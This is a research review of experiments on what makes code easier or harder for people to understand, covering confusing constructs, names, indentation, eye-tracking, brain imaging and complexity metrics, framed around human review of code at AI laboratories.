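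Chin and Holmes think choices like these help explain why results in the field so often conflict. For example, one experiment found that comments made code seem more readable without improving comprehension, and a replication found the opposite. They measured 604,000 methods from 49 large projects in five programming languages to see what small samples might miss. Common code metrics varied widely even among methods of similar length, so two researchers who each pick a handful of methods could easily get different results. Most of the metrics also rose with method length, which controlled experiments usually keep within a narrow range.

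Chin and Holmes had no participants. They reason that in large, professionally managed projects, someone wrote and someone reviewed every method, so at least one person must have found it comprehensible. This gives them realistic code and readers who knew the project, but no information about how long those readers took or what they got wrong. The reasoning also assumes that people write and review the code. The Claude Code team already lets some AI-written changes merge without any person's approval, and a method's presence in a codebase like that is not evidence that anyone has understood it.

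## Which features of code make it easier or harder to understand?

A twenty-line snippet doesn't represent a training codebase well, but it lets an experimenter change one thing and keep the rest the same. If two versions of a function behave identically and readers make more mistakes with one of them, the change probably caused the extra mistakes.

### Small confusing constructs

Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, looked for the smallest pieces of code that mislead programmers, which they called "atoms of confusion". They took candidates from C code already known to be confusing, paired each with a clearer equivalent, and asked 73 participants to work out by hand what short programs would do. One atom is an increment inside a larger statement:

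```c
int step = 4;
int last = step++;
```

The expression `step++` adds 1 to `step` but keeps the old value for the assignment, so `last` becomes 4 and `step` becomes 5. A reader who thinks the addition comes first will believe that both are 5. Splitting the statement removes the trap:

```c
int step = 4;
int last = step;
step = step + 1;
```

Participants made significantly more mistakes when the code contained an atom of confusion. The clearer version has an extra line and more symbols, so it would score as harder on both line count and Halstead's volume.

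Atoms of confusion are also common. In *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects*, Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues (2018) searched 14 popular C and C++ projects for the 15 known kinds and found millions of them, about one in every 23 lines.

Langhout and Aniche repeated the experiment in Java with 132 computer science students, in *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021). Seven of the 14 atoms they tested led to significantly more mistakes, and students were between 2.7 and 56 times more likely to make a mistake when one of these was present. The larger figures are rough because each student saw only seven snippets, so each version of an atom got about 33 answers on average. When students saw the two versions side by side, they judged the one with the atom more confusing or less readable for ten of the 14 atoms, including some that hadn't significantly increased mistakes.

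Most research code is in Python, which has no `++` but has its own atoms of confusion. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites an experiment in which these atoms made Python code harder to understand and took more visual effort to read.

All of this evidence depends on people running code in their heads. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (2020), Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues listened to programmers talk through confusing snippets, and found that they sometimes answered correctly without understanding the code, or incorrectly despite understanding it. The researchers came to doubt that correct answers are enough for studying comprehension. The experiments on atoms are therefore strong evidence about tracing errors, but weaker evidence about whether a reader knows what the code is for.

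### Names

Names affect how well programmers understand what code is for. In *What's in a Name?*, Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues (2006) asked over 100 programmers to describe 12 functions in which the names were full words, abbreviations or single letters. Full words led to the best descriptions, but often they were not significantly better than abbreviations.

Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017), in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, gave 72 professional C# developers a different task, finding a defect. The developers were 19% faster on average when the names were full words, and abbreviations were not significantly better than single letters. In many of Lawrie's comparisons, by contrast, abbreviations did about as well as full words. The difference in tasks may explain the different results, and so may the abbreviations themselves, since a short form only helps someone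 who recognises it. A machine-learning engineer easily reads `lr` as "learning rate", but a newcomer may learn no more from it than from `x`.

A name can also be wrong. Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, had nine professional developers study six methods from real utility code, either with the original names or with single letters. In three of the six, the original names gave no significant advantage, which Avidan and Feitelson put down to poor and even misleading names. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the explanation is plausible. Suppose someone swaps the names `norm` and `limit` throughout the `scale` function, which shrinks any change to the network's weights that exceeds a limit:

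```python
    if limit > norm:
        return norm / limit
```

The function still behaves correctly, but a reader who trusts the names will conclude that it shrinks small changes and leaves large ones alone, which is the reverse of what it does. A misleading name can therefore be worse than a meaningless one, because a reader who sees only `c` and `d` at least knows that they have to find out what the values are.

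### Indentation

Almost every programmer believes that indentation makes code easier to understand, but experiments gave conflicting results for decades. Of the two that Feitelson compares, *Program Indentation and Comprehensibility* (Miara, Musselman and colleagues, 1983) found a significant benefit, and *Indentation* (Bauer, Siegmund and colleagues, 2019) found none. *Indentation in Source Code* (Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues, 2023) later found that readers took almost three times as long when code was not indented.

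| Experiment | Readers | Code and task | No indentation | Indented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miara and colleagues | 54 novices and 32 more experienced students | One Pascal program of 102 statements; quiz marked out of 10 | 4.5 (novices), 6.3 (experienced) | 6.0 and 7.5, with two spaces |
| Bauer and colleagues | 22 people, mostly students | Four Java programs of 17 lines; predict the output | 73% correct, median 95 seconds | 77% correct, median 93 seconds, with four spaces |
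| Morzeck and colleagues | 10 students and 10 professionals | Twelve Java programs with 48 lines of `if` and print statements; predict the output | 134 seconds | 48 seconds |

Bauer and colleagues estimated that they would have needed 304 participants to detect a small effect reliably. But a threefold difference in time would have been obvious even with 22, so sample size can't explain the gap between the last two rows. The code does. Their short programs looped through a list and did arithmetic on it, with deliberately uninformative names, and readers probably spent most of their time on the arithmetic. Morzeck and colleagues removed everything of that kind, so that the only difficulty left was finding the right branch:

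```java
if (a > 10) {
if (b > 10) {
print(1);
} else {
print(2);
}
} else {
print(3);
}
```

If `a` is 5, this prints 3. When the code is indented, a reader who sees that the first condition is false can jump straight to the `else` that lines up with it. Without indentation, the reader has to work through the inner `if` to find out which `else` belongs to which `if`.

The same researchers later turned this idea into a model that counts the elements a reader must pass. For `a` = 5, the indented version takes three steps (the condition, its `else` and the result), while the unindented version takes five, because the reader must also pass the inner `if` and its `else`. If `a` and `b` are both 20, the reader goes from top to bottom in either version, so the model predicts no difference. The researchers tested the model on 27 people with computer-generated code. Unindented code took 2.13 times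 as long as indented code, and the gap widened when readers could skip more code. The widening held for the participants as a group, but the researchers could detect it in only some individuals.

Indentation helps when a reader has to follow branches and can skip some of them. Morzeck and colleagues expect a smaller effect in industrial code, where readers have other things to work out. The effect also matters little in practice, because Python requires indentation and formatting tools add it automatically to code in most other languages.

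Readers misjudged how much formatting helped them. Miara's students rated code indented by six spaces as the easiest but scored best with two. Morzeck's participants found code with curly braces slightly less demanding, although braces had no significant overall effect on how long they took.

### Comments and method chains

Börstler and Paech (2016), in *The Role of Method Chains and Comments in Software Readability and Comprehension*, similarly found that comments changed how readable students rated code but not how well they did on a comprehension test. The 104 students were given Java code with different kinds of comment, and with or without method chains. They rated its readability and then filled in words missing from it. A method chain applies several operations in one expression, such as `text.trim().toLowerCase().split(" ")`, instead of giving each intermediate result its own line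 and name. Method chains had no significant effect on the ratings or the test scores, so there is little basis for a rule against them.

Chin and Holmes point out that a replication contradicted the result for comments. Participants in *Investigating the Readability of Test Code* (2024) rated test code (code that checks whether other code works) as more readable when it had comments, which is consistent with Börstler and Paech on ratings alone.

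Comments are hard to study as a single feature because their effect depends on their content. "Add 1 to step" repeats the code, whereas "norm is measured before averaging across machines" gives readers information they couldn't get from the function. If the second comment is out of date, it will mislead them as a wrong name would. An experiment that compares code with and without comments therefore measures only the value of those particular comments.

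### Nesting, conditions and extracted functions

The best evidence on nesting comes from an online experiment with 275 participants and 32 Java methods, reported in Lubo Argumedo's *Influencia del uso de recomendaciones de legibilidad en la facilidad de comprensión* (2019). Some methods minimized nesting and others did not, and some contained logical errors. With less nesting, participants understood the code faster and were more confident in their understanding, and there were signs that they found bugs more easily. Avoiding do-while loops, another popular rule, made no significant difference to any of these.

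This supports the early-return version of `scale` over the nested one, in line with Cognitive Complexity. It doesn't show that each extra level of nesting makes code exactly one point harder to understand, as the metric's scoring implies.

Programmers can also reduce nesting by joining two conditions with `and` instead of putting one `if` inside another, but this has drawbacks too. Experts prefer joined conditions, but according to Wiese, Rafferty and colleagues, many students who know this still call the novice style more readable, and they understand both styles about equally well. Joined conditions also get long. Ajami and colleagues tested 220 professional developers on short snippets and found that longer conditions and negations made code harder to understand. The developers got 415 of 1,583 questions wrong, according to Shape of Code's *How should involved if statement conditionals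 be structured* (2020). Joining conditions may therefore only replace nesting that is hard to read with a condition that is hard to read.

Another way is to move the inner block into its own function. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment where 32 novices did 16 short tasks, with some code split into separate functions and some kept in one piece. Splitting could disrupt the novices' understanding and make the code harder for them to read, even though it gave the block a potentially helpful name. An experienced engineer reading a long file might well benefit from the same change, because a good function name can save them from reading the body.

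### Why the effects do not add up to a score

Based on these experiments, a laboratory could reasonably tell its coding agents to write names in full, avoid the constructs that reliably cause errors, and return early instead of nesting. None of this changes what the code does, and a tool can check much of it. Someone might also want to score a whole program by giving each feature a weight based on its measured effect and adding up the weights.

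A weighted sum gives each feature the same effect whatever surrounds it, and the experiments on indentation contradict this. Miara and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment by Weissman in which indentation helped slightly in programs without comments and did serious harm in programs with them. Weissman suspected that awkward page breaks were partly to blame. Norcio later found nearly the reverse, with the best results for indented programs that had a line of comment in each section. In a third experiment, novices reading COBOL did best with indentation alone and worse when the experimenters added blank lines, but professionals showed no such interaction. These are old experiments on printed listings, and any one of them could be a fluke, but together they give little reason to expect one fixed weight for indentation to suit every program.

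In newer experiments, the effect of indentation also depends on context. In the Java experiment on atoms, missing indentation confused students only when the code also lacked braces. In Morzeck's experiment, removing indentation from code with large sections to skip made readers 4.8 times slower when the code had braces and 2.7 times slower when it did not. The experimenters had expected braces to help with unindented code and called the result counter-intuitive.

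The effect of some features also seems to depend on who is reading. Morzeck found no significant difference between students and professionals, probably because following simple branches takes no special knowledge. But Lubo Argumedo cites earlier evidence that writing names like `maxNorm` instead of `max_norm` helps beginners in particular. In his own experiment, nesting had a stronger effect on how participants with better English rated readability and their own confidence. A weight estimated from students could therefore be wrong for an AI laboratory's engineers, and nobody has estimated one from such engineers.

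Even if the effects were stable, comparing them would require a common unit. Full-word names saved time in finding defects, atoms of confusion caused mistakes in predicting output, and comments raised ratings. How to weigh time against mistakes depends on the reader's task. For an overseer deciding whether to start an expensive training run, a single misreading could matter more than an hour saved, while someone looking for the right file to edit might prefer speed. Statistical significance doesn't help with this weighing, because a significant effect can be small. In *An Empirical Study on the Impact of String Interpolation on Program Readability* (2026), readers were significantly faster with code that built text by inserting values into a template than with code that joined fragments together, but the choice accounted for only about 2% of the variation in their times.

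A sum over features also treats every line as equally important. A confusing increment may never matter in a function that prints progress messages, but the same increment in the code that selects training examples could leave some data out of training. Some of the worst mistakes, such as converting raw scores into probabilities twice, come from several lines together, even when each line is clear.

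## What do eye movements and brain activity show?

Eye trackers and brain scanners collect data while people read code, whereas readers answer questions only after they finish and can rate only the difficulty they notice. The instruments can therefore detect effort that readers never report. An eye tracker can also show which line of a function slowed a reader down, which total reading time cannot. But these instruments measure where people look and how much effort they make, so researchers have to infer understanding from those measurements.

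### From gaze to data

An eye tracker films the eyes under infrared light and calculates where on the screen they are pointing. Its raw output is a long list of times and screen coordinates, often with the size of the pupils. The cheapest devices cost about 100 euros, according to Dörzapf, Peitek and colleagues, in *Data Analysis Tools Affect Outcomes of Eye-Tracking Studies* (2024). Software then turns the list into a few standard measures:

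- A fixation is a pause on one spot, typically for 150 to 600 milliseconds, during which the reader takes in information.
- A saccade is the jump between two fixations. It lasts 10 to 100 milliseconds, and the reader is effectively blind during it.
- A regression is a jump back to earlier text. In ordinary English prose, 10% to 15% of fixations follow one.
- An area of interest is a region that the researcher marks on the screen, such as a function's name, so that the software can count the fixations inside it and add up their length.
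- Pupil dilation is the average difference between the pupil's diameter during the task and its diameter at the start.

Researchers usually take long fixations, frequent regressions and wide pupils as signs of effort, and many fixations as a sign of inefficient searching. Both inferences assume that people try to interpret something as soon as they see it and keep looking at it until they understand it. Neither assumption always holds. Someone who stares at `norm / limit` may be confused by it, think it is the most important line, or still be thinking about the line above.

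Researchers can interpret the same measurement in opposite ways. Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis (2025), in *GazeCopilot*, treat an average fixation longer than 241 milliseconds as a sign that a programmer may be struggling. Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Structure*, suggest that longer fixations in their own experiment may reflect deeper processing. Regressions are also ambiguous, because a reader might return to the top of a loop after losing track or because the program goes back there. Pupils also respond to light, so a brighter screen can hide a change in effort. Su and colleagues note that researchers often combine gaze with interviews or test results for this reason. They also cite an experiment in which changing the background styling of a code editor changed novices' eye movements but did not significantly affect how well they understood the code.

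Even the number of fixations depends on the analysis software. One common method counts eye movements below a set speed as fixations and faster ones as saccades. Another groups gaze points into a fixation if they stay close together for long enough. Dörzapf and colleagues reviewed 97 eye-tracking studies in software engineering and found that 32 didn't name their analysis tool. They then reanalysed the data from three studies with two free tools, Ogama and PyGaze, on their default settings. One of the studies had found that better programmers made shorter fixations. That result was weaker with Ogama and reversed with PyGaze. The default settings may have suited the data badly, but many researchers probably use them too.

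### Do experts read code in a different order?

The best-known result is that experts jump around in code more than novices do. In *Eye Movements in Code Reading* (2015), Busjahn, Bednarik and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 14 beginners at several points in a Java course and of six professional software engineers. Each person read short programs and, after each one, either summarised it, gave the final value of a variable or answered a multiple-choice question. The beginners also read short passages of English. The researchers counted an eye movement as linear if it did not go backwards in the text.

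| | Beginners, English | Beginners, code (start of course) | Beginners, code (whole course) | Professionals, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear eye movements | 80% | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Words or code elements looked at | 83% | 60% | 52% | 41% |

The professionals also made longer jumps. Busjahn and colleagues suggest that the professionals knew which parts of a program mattered and followed the order in which it would run. But the two groups read mostly different programs, with only two in common, and the professionals' other programs were more complex, with more conditions and loops to jump between. The comparison of English with code is also limited, because it comes from only six beginners. On most measures all six differed in the same direction, the only result that could have been statistically significant with so few people.

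To test whether readers follow a program's running order, the researchers compared the sequence of lines that each person looked at with two reference sequences. One goes from top to bottom, and the other is the order in which the computer runs the lines. For this program, the running order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, 2:

```python
n = 3
while n > 1:
    print(n)
    n = n - 1
```

An algorithm that biologists use to compare DNA sequences aligns the reader's gaze with each reference order. It adds 3 points for a match and subtracts 3 for a mismatch, 2 for an extra look and 1 for a skipped line. Against the running order, a reader who traces the loop perfectly scores 24, and one who reads the program twice from top to bottom scores 18, so the method has trouble distinguishing tracing from rereading. The professionals' gaze fit the running order better than the top-to-bottom order, with average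 scores of −90 and −162. Beginners scored about the same on both. Scores from different groups are hard to compare because every extra look lowers the score, and readers make more extra looks in longer programs.

Two replications had different results on whether experience affects how people read code. Peachock and colleagues recorded 33 students reading C++ and found that beginners and more advanced students read code less linearly than English, with no significant difference between the groups. In *What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?* (2020), Peitek, Siegmund and Apel gave 12 novices and 19 advanced graduate students programs from the same set of ten. The more experienced group moved their eyes up and down between lines more and along lines less, which partly supports Busjahn and colleagues. However, the groups did not differ in the length of their jumps or in how closely they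 followed either reference order.

Peitek and colleagues also measured how much each program requires a reader to jump between lines. They added up the distances, in lines, between each function call and the function it calls, then divided the total by the average function length. A program with one call across 9 lines and an average function length of 5.5 lines scores 9 / 5.5 = 1.64. The ten programs scored from 0 to 20, and this score affected eye movements more than the reader's experience did. A jumpy gaze may therefore reflect the placement of functions more than the reader's skill.

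### Predicting understanding from gaze

A model might detect confusion from a pattern across many gaze measures, although no single measure identifies it. Fritz and colleagues tried this with 15 developers who read short C# programs while sensors recorded data from their eyes, brains and skin. Fixations, saccades and pupil size all helped predict which tasks the developers found difficult.

*Predicting Code Comprehension* (2024) combines eye movements with the code being read. A 400-millisecond fixation means little unless one knows whether the reader was looking at a bracket or a loop condition. Alakmeh and colleagues trained a neural network that receives the sequence of fixations and the code under each one, using recordings of 27 people doing 16 short comprehension tasks. It predicted both comprehension and perceived difficulty significantly better than the existing methods they compared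 it with. It also did better than versions that used only gaze or only code, which shows that a reader's eye movements contain information missing from the code.

This is the most promising use of gaze for oversight, because the model predicts how well one person understands one piece of code. But 27 people and 16 tasks give at most 432 readings, which is little data for a neural network. A laboratory would also need the model to work on new code, and 16 short tasks cannot represent the variety of a training codebase. Above all, the model learns from answers to comprehension questions, so it cannot learn to detect misunderstandings that those questions miss.

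### What a brain scan measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that follow brain cell activity. It can locate activity to within a few millimetres, but the blood takes several seconds to respond. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It detects changes within milliseconds but locates their source only roughly.

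A person reading code in a scanner is also seeing, moving their eyes and trying to keep still. To remove this activity, researchers record a second task, called a control task or baseline, and subtract it:

activity due to understanding = activity while reading code − activity during the control task

The brain activity that an fMRI study attributes to understanding code depends on what the control task has in common with reading code. Siegmund, Kästner and colleagues (2014) ran what *Source Code Comprehension* describes as the first fMRI study in which people had to understand code. They scanned 17 programmers reading short snippets and subtracted the activity recorded while the programmers searched similar code for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket. Both tasks involve looking at code, so the remaining activity should come from working out what the code does. Activity remained in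 five brain regions that other studies associate with working memory, attention and language. Siegmund and colleagues concluded that language processing is an essential part of understanding programs.

Ivanova and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion by comparing code with sentences that described the same problems. Code strongly activated a network that people use for logic, mathematics and other demanding tasks, while the brain's language system responded weakly or not at all. A 2023 paper has a similar conclusion as its title, *Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers of the Human Brain*.

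These results may conflict less than they appear to. Searching for a missing bracket requires little language processing, so subtracting the brain activity during that task leaves any language processing in the result, whereas a comparison with sentences sets a much higher standard for what counts as language. The studies also used different code and different people, so the control task may not be the whole explanation. Inferring a mental process from an active region is also risky, because the same region can be active in many kinds of task. For example, Brodmann area 6, one of Siegmund's five regions, also appears in studies of language, arithmetic and visual memory.

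### How the control task changes the result

Bergum, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of the Baseline in Neuroimaging Experiments on Program Comprehension*, tested the effect of the control task. They recorded EEG from 20 people, mostly students, who alternated between understanding Java snippets and four control tasks: reading a short English text, adding and subtracting numbers, solving visual pattern puzzles, and looking at a cross while trying to relax. They measured mental load by dividing the strength of slow theta waves by that of faster alpha waves, a ratio that tends to rise with effort.

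The choice of control task significantly changed how much load understanding code appeared to add. Suppose the ratio is 1.9 while someone reads code, 1.5 while they look at the cross and 1.8 while they solve a puzzle. Understanding the code then appears to add 0.4 compared with the cross but 0.1 compared with the puzzle. The actual differences were small by the usual standards, and the largest was between the cross and the puzzles. Looking at the cross is the most common control task in brain-imaging studies, but 17 of the 20 participants reported that their minds wandered during it, so researchers who use it are subtracting the effect of an unknown amount of daydreaming.

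Bergum and colleagues recommend the puzzles as a default control task. Participants' mental load and eye movements during the puzzles were the most similar to those during code reading, so subtracting brain activity during the puzzles should make small differences between two kinds of code easier to see. This makes the puzzles a good choice for comparing two versions of a function. However, the measured size of a brain response depends on the control task, so a laboratory could not set a limit above which code counts as too hard unless everyone used the same one.

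### Names and confusing constructs

Brain imaging is more convincing when it compares people reading two versions of the same code, because most of the unrelated brain activity is the same in both. In *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension* (2017), Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues scanned 11 programmers who read code with or without helpful names and with neat or disrupted layout. Helpful names led to lower activation, which supports Brooks's idea that familiar cues, or beacons, save a reader from working through every line. Layout made much less difference, and Bergum and colleagues think the control task may have been too unlike code reading to reveal an effect that small.

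Lower brain activation does not show that the names themselves reduced the effort. Brains On Code, a research project at Saarland University, proposes recording gaze at the same time to check whether the difference in activation arises while people look at names. The project reports that one of its recent studies found this link.

EEG is fast enough to measure the response to a single fixation. In *Unexpected but informative* (2024), Bergum, Maurer and colleagues recorded EEG while people read code snippets with and without atoms of confusion, which are small constructs that often mislead programmers. When readers looked at a confusing construct, the voltage at the front of the scalp rose. A similar rise occurs when people read a sentence with an unexpected but plausible word. The researchers suggest that in both cases readers are updating their idea of what they are reading.

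According to *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, which reused the recordings, 24 people read 72 snippets each, and 1,432 of the 1,728 readings were good enough to analyse. The response appears 400 to 800 milliseconds after the eyes land on the code, and researchers average it over many people to separate it from noise. The averaged response can therefore help identify constructs that confuse programmers in general, but a single recording would be a poor test of whether one line confuses one overseer. The response would probably also not appear when an overseer misses a mistake while reading.

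### Complexity metrics and the brain

In *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics* (2021), Peitek, Apel and colleagues used fMRI to test whether complexity metrics reflect the effort of reading code. They scanned 19 people reading short snippets of varying complexity and, as a control task, searching for brackets. They compared about 40 metrics with the participants' brain activity, response times, accuracy and complexity ratings.

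The metrics fell into four classes. Three were familiar: size (such as lines of code), vocabulary (such as Halstead's counts of symbols) and control flow (such as McCabe's count of branches). The fourth was data flow, which concerns how many earlier values each operation depends on. For example, `a = b + c` depends on the lines that last changed `b` and `c`, which a reader has to remember or find.

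Peitek and colleagues found that the complexity metrics explained participants' responses only to a limited degree. Most notably, longer code demanded more attention, and code with a larger vocabulary put more load on working memory. Both findings are plausible, because a reader has to look at every line and keep track of every distinct name. Peitek and colleagues concluded that their results support earlier warnings about the validity of complexity metrics.

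The study mainly helps explain why some counts might predict difficulty. Response times alone could show that people take longer over code with many names, but not whether they are searching the page or struggling to remember. The evidence for this explanation is still thin, because longer code tends to have a larger vocabulary and a small set of snippets cannot separate the two effects well. With about 40 metrics and several responses, some correlations will also look strong by chance, so the pattern across a whole class of metrics is more trustworthy than the figure for any one of them. That pattern does not support using a metric instead of testing readers.

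### Effort without understanding

Working harder to read code does not always mean understanding it better. Peitek, Bergum and colleagues recorded the gaze and brain activity of 37 people who read up to 32 Java snippets (*Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience*, 2022). The participants who answered quickly and correctly had a lower mental load, skipped more of the code and returned to it less. Years of experience predicted performance poorly, while participants' estimates of their own ability predicted it fairly well.

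On a test with known answers, low effort and selective reading are signs of skill. An overseer reading unfamiliar code has no answer key, so the same signals could come from inattention. Even skilled selective reading can miss errors, as Peitek and colleagues discovered by accident in their study of reading order. Three of the versions with meaningless names contained an unintended mistake. In one, the program created an object called `cjviij` and then used `cjviij1`, which did not exist, so it could not run. Novices noticed such errors in 7 of 11 cases, and the more experienced programmers in 2 of 7. The difference was not statistically significant, but one experienced programmer explained that they recognised a name without checking every character, and another said they were used to their editor underlining such mistakes. If a program runs despite using the wrong variable, the editor wouldn't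 underline it, and an overseer with the same habits could miss it.

Gaze data should be better evidence that somebody has not read a line than that they have understood it. An overseer who approves a change to `scale` without ever looking at the division can hardly have checked it. Detecting a skipped line still requires accurate recordings. Busjahn and colleagues had to correct many of theirs by hand because the recorded gaze had drifted above or below the text, and they could still match only 73% of the professionals' fixations to a line of code.

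The conditions in these experiments also differ greatly from those of real oversight. Su and colleagues had participants rest their chin and forehead on a support and read programs that fit on one screen. Bergum and colleagues needed about two hours per person to record at most one hour of tasks. Most brain-imaging studies also remove helpful names, so they provide little evidence about how people read well-named code.

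Using realistic code can change a study's findings. In an earlier study, ten developers who summarised Java methods looked more at a method's first line, which gives its name and inputs, than at its body. Abid, Bryant and colleagues recorded five experts and 13 novices doing the same task inside large open-source projects. In a companion analysis by members of the group, 18 developers who could scroll and switch between files looked more at the body than at the first line. An overseer who can open other files may read differently again when reviewing a change that depends on code another AI agent has just written.

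## Does any code metric predict whether a person understands?

No tested metric predicts well whether a given person will understand a given piece of code. A few predict moderately well how long people take on average and how hard they say the code is. The difference matters to an overseer because a confident misreading can let a faulty training run start, while slow reading just takes more time.

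### The study of 121 metrics

Scalabrino and colleagues ran the most thorough direct test. They took five methods from each of ten Java systems, including a mail client, a database engine and a machine-learning toolkit. An algorithm picked methods of 30 to 70 lines whose metrics differed from one another as much as possible. The 63 readers were 38 bachelor's students, nine master's students, three doctoral students and 13 professional developers. Each got eight methods, but some stopped early, leaving 444 evaluations, about nine per method.

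Readers could open the other code that a method used and could search the web. When they were ready, they clicked either "I understood the method" or "I cannot understand the method". Those who claimed to understand then lost sight of the code and answered three questions. One asked what a name meant (such as the abbreviation "CMS"), another what a call to a different part of the project was for, and the last why the method used some outside component, such as a database library. Scalabrino and colleagues turned the clicks, times and answers into six outcomes:

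- Perceived understanding is whether the reader claimed to understand the method.
- Time is how many seconds the reader took before making that claim. Readers who gave up have no time.
- Actual understanding is the share of the three questions answered correctly, with 0 for readers who gave up.
- A reader passes by answering at least two of the three questions correctly.
- Timed understanding is the combined score for correct answers and speed.
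- Deceptiveness, which amounts to false understanding, is when a reader claims to understand but does not pass.

Of the 121 metrics, 105 describe the code itself. They include line counts, cyclomatic complexity, Halstead's volume and the features used by the readability models. Another 11 describe documentation, for example how many votes Stack Overflow users gave to "how to" questions about the classes a method uses. The last five concern the developer, including years of Java experience and how widely used, and so probably how familiar, the method's libraries are.

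Scalabrino and colleagues dropped metrics that nearly duplicated others and correlated the remaining 73 with the outcomes. They also trained several kinds of statistical model to predict each outcome from a combination of metrics. The table gives the strongest single correlation and the best combined model for each outcome. For the models, an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and r is Pearson's correlation between predicted and actual values.

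| Outcome | Most strongly correlated metric | Kendall's tau | Best combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | Length of the longest line | −0.13 | AUC 0.69 |
| | Years of Java experience | 0.13 | |
| Time | How conditions are spread over the lines | 0.11 | r = 0.18 |
| Actual understanding | Vocabulary shared between blocks of code | −0.16 | r = 0.37 |
| Pass | Not calculated separately | | AUC 0.72 |
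| Timed understanding | How conditions are spread over the lines | −0.16 | r = 0.36 |
| Deceptiveness | Layout of fixed values, such as numbers | 0.11 | AUC 0.70 |

These correlations are very weak. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.16 means that the metric and the outcome put 58% of pairs in the same order and 42% in opposite orders. For 51 of the 73 metrics, tau was below 0.1 for every outcome. The strongest correlation with actual understanding also has the opposite sign to the one the metric's designers expected, since they thought shared vocabulary would make code easier to follow. Some of the weak correlations are probably due to chance. In the first version of the study, which had 324 evaluations, Scalabrino and colleagues found that ten metrics correlated slightly with time, but only one remained once they had 444 evaluations.

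Combining metrics helped, but not enough to be useful. The best model for predicting how long readers took was off by an average of about two minutes, when the average time was 143 seconds. The best models for actual understanding were typically off by about one question out of three. The best classifier for passing misclassified 33% of the evaluations, while always predicting failure would have misclassified about 49%.

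Even these figures probably overstate how well the models predict. The researchers tested a model by training it on 443 evaluations and predicting the one left out. The training data still included about eight other people's results for the same method, all with the same code metric values. The model could therefore learn how hard that method was without learning what makes code hard. An overseer would need predictions for code that nobody had read yet, which this procedure doesn't test.

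### How often readers were wrong about understanding

The same data gives one of the few direct estimates of false understanding. Readers claimed to understand the method in about 69% of evaluations. In about 20% of all evaluations, they claimed to understand it but did not pass, so about 29% of the claims (20/69) were wrong.

The result is the same in the counts that De Silva and colleagues published for 440 of the evaluations, where 89 of 304 claims were false. If understanding means answering all three questions correctly, the share of false claims rises to 75%. Scalabrino and colleagues consider all three correct answers necessary for full understanding, but they used the more lenient standard to measure deceptiveness.

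The failures also matter for oversight. In 136 of the 225 evaluations without a pass, the reader admitted to not understanding. In the other 89, the reader did not admit this, so asking only "did you understand this?" would have missed 40% of the failures.

These rates depend on the questions. Readers could no longer see the code when they answered, so some may have understood a method but forgotten a detail. Others may have guessed correctly, since the questions were multiple choice. Most of the readers were bachelor's students reading unfamiliar projects, and an experienced engineer might make fewer false claims about code from a familiar codebase. The 29% is therefore good evidence that false understanding is common, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the rate at an AI laboratory.

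Asking developers to describe code precisely can reveal that they don't understand it as well as they thought. Scalabrino and colleagues interviewed five experienced developers and showed them a method that had taken readers a long time and still misled some of them. Three of the five said they understood it, but when the interviewers asked for a precise description, one of the three realised that he didn't know why the method contained a loop. Four of the five gave up on the method that readers in the main study had found hardest, yet two of the five called it understandable.

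The metrics were poor predictors of when a reader would falsely claim to understand. When the combined models predicted a false claim, they were right about 31% of the time, compared with 20% for evaluations picked at random. They also missed about half of the false claims.

### Weak signal or no signal?

Soon after the first version of the study, Asher Trockman and colleagues (2018) reanalysed its data and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They suspected that understanding depends on several features at once, which a separate test of each metric would miss. They used LASSO regression, which chooses a weight β for each metric so as to minimise

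prediction error + λ × Σ|β|

The second term is a penalty on large weights. As λ grows, it pushes the weights of unhelpful metrics to exactly zero, so the model keeps only a few. With 121 metrics and 324 evaluations, an ordinary regression would probably fit chance patterns, and the penalty reduces that risk. Scalabrino and colleagues write that the model predicted whether a reader would pass with an AUC of 0.64. Trockman's group found that some features had a small but statistically significant relation to understanding, and suggested that more data might make a useful metric possible.

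Scalabrino and colleagues then collected the extra 120 evaluations and tried more kinds of model, which raised the AUC to 0.72. They accepted that combined metrics work better than single ones but maintained that the predictions were too inaccurate for practical use.

The two groups therefore agree on most of the evidence. An AUC of 0.64 or 0.72 is better than guessing, so the metrics contain some information about understanding. Whether they are useful depends on the task. A team that can review only a tenth of its functions might reasonably use a weak signal to choose which ones, as long as it doesn't assume that people understand the rest.

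### Cognitive Complexity, time and ratings

Scalabrino's study did not include Cognitive Complexity, SonarSource's metric that penalises nesting. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) tested it in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*. They searched for earlier experiments whose code and results were both available, and found ten, with 427 snippets and about 24,000 individual evaluations. They calculated the metric for every snippet, correlated it with readers' average results in each experiment, and combined the correlations in a meta-analysis:

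| Outcome | Experiments | Snippets | Combined correlation | Range across experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correctness | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of how easy the code is | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

People took longer over code with a higher Cognitive Complexity score and rated it as harder, but they made only slightly more mistakes. In at least one experiment they did better on the more complex code. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers made up for the difficulty by taking more time until they were sure of their answers. If so, the metric is more useful for estimating how long a review will take than for predicting whether the reviewer will get it right. An overseer with thousands of changes to approve may not have the extra time, and the experiments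 don't show how accurate people are without it.

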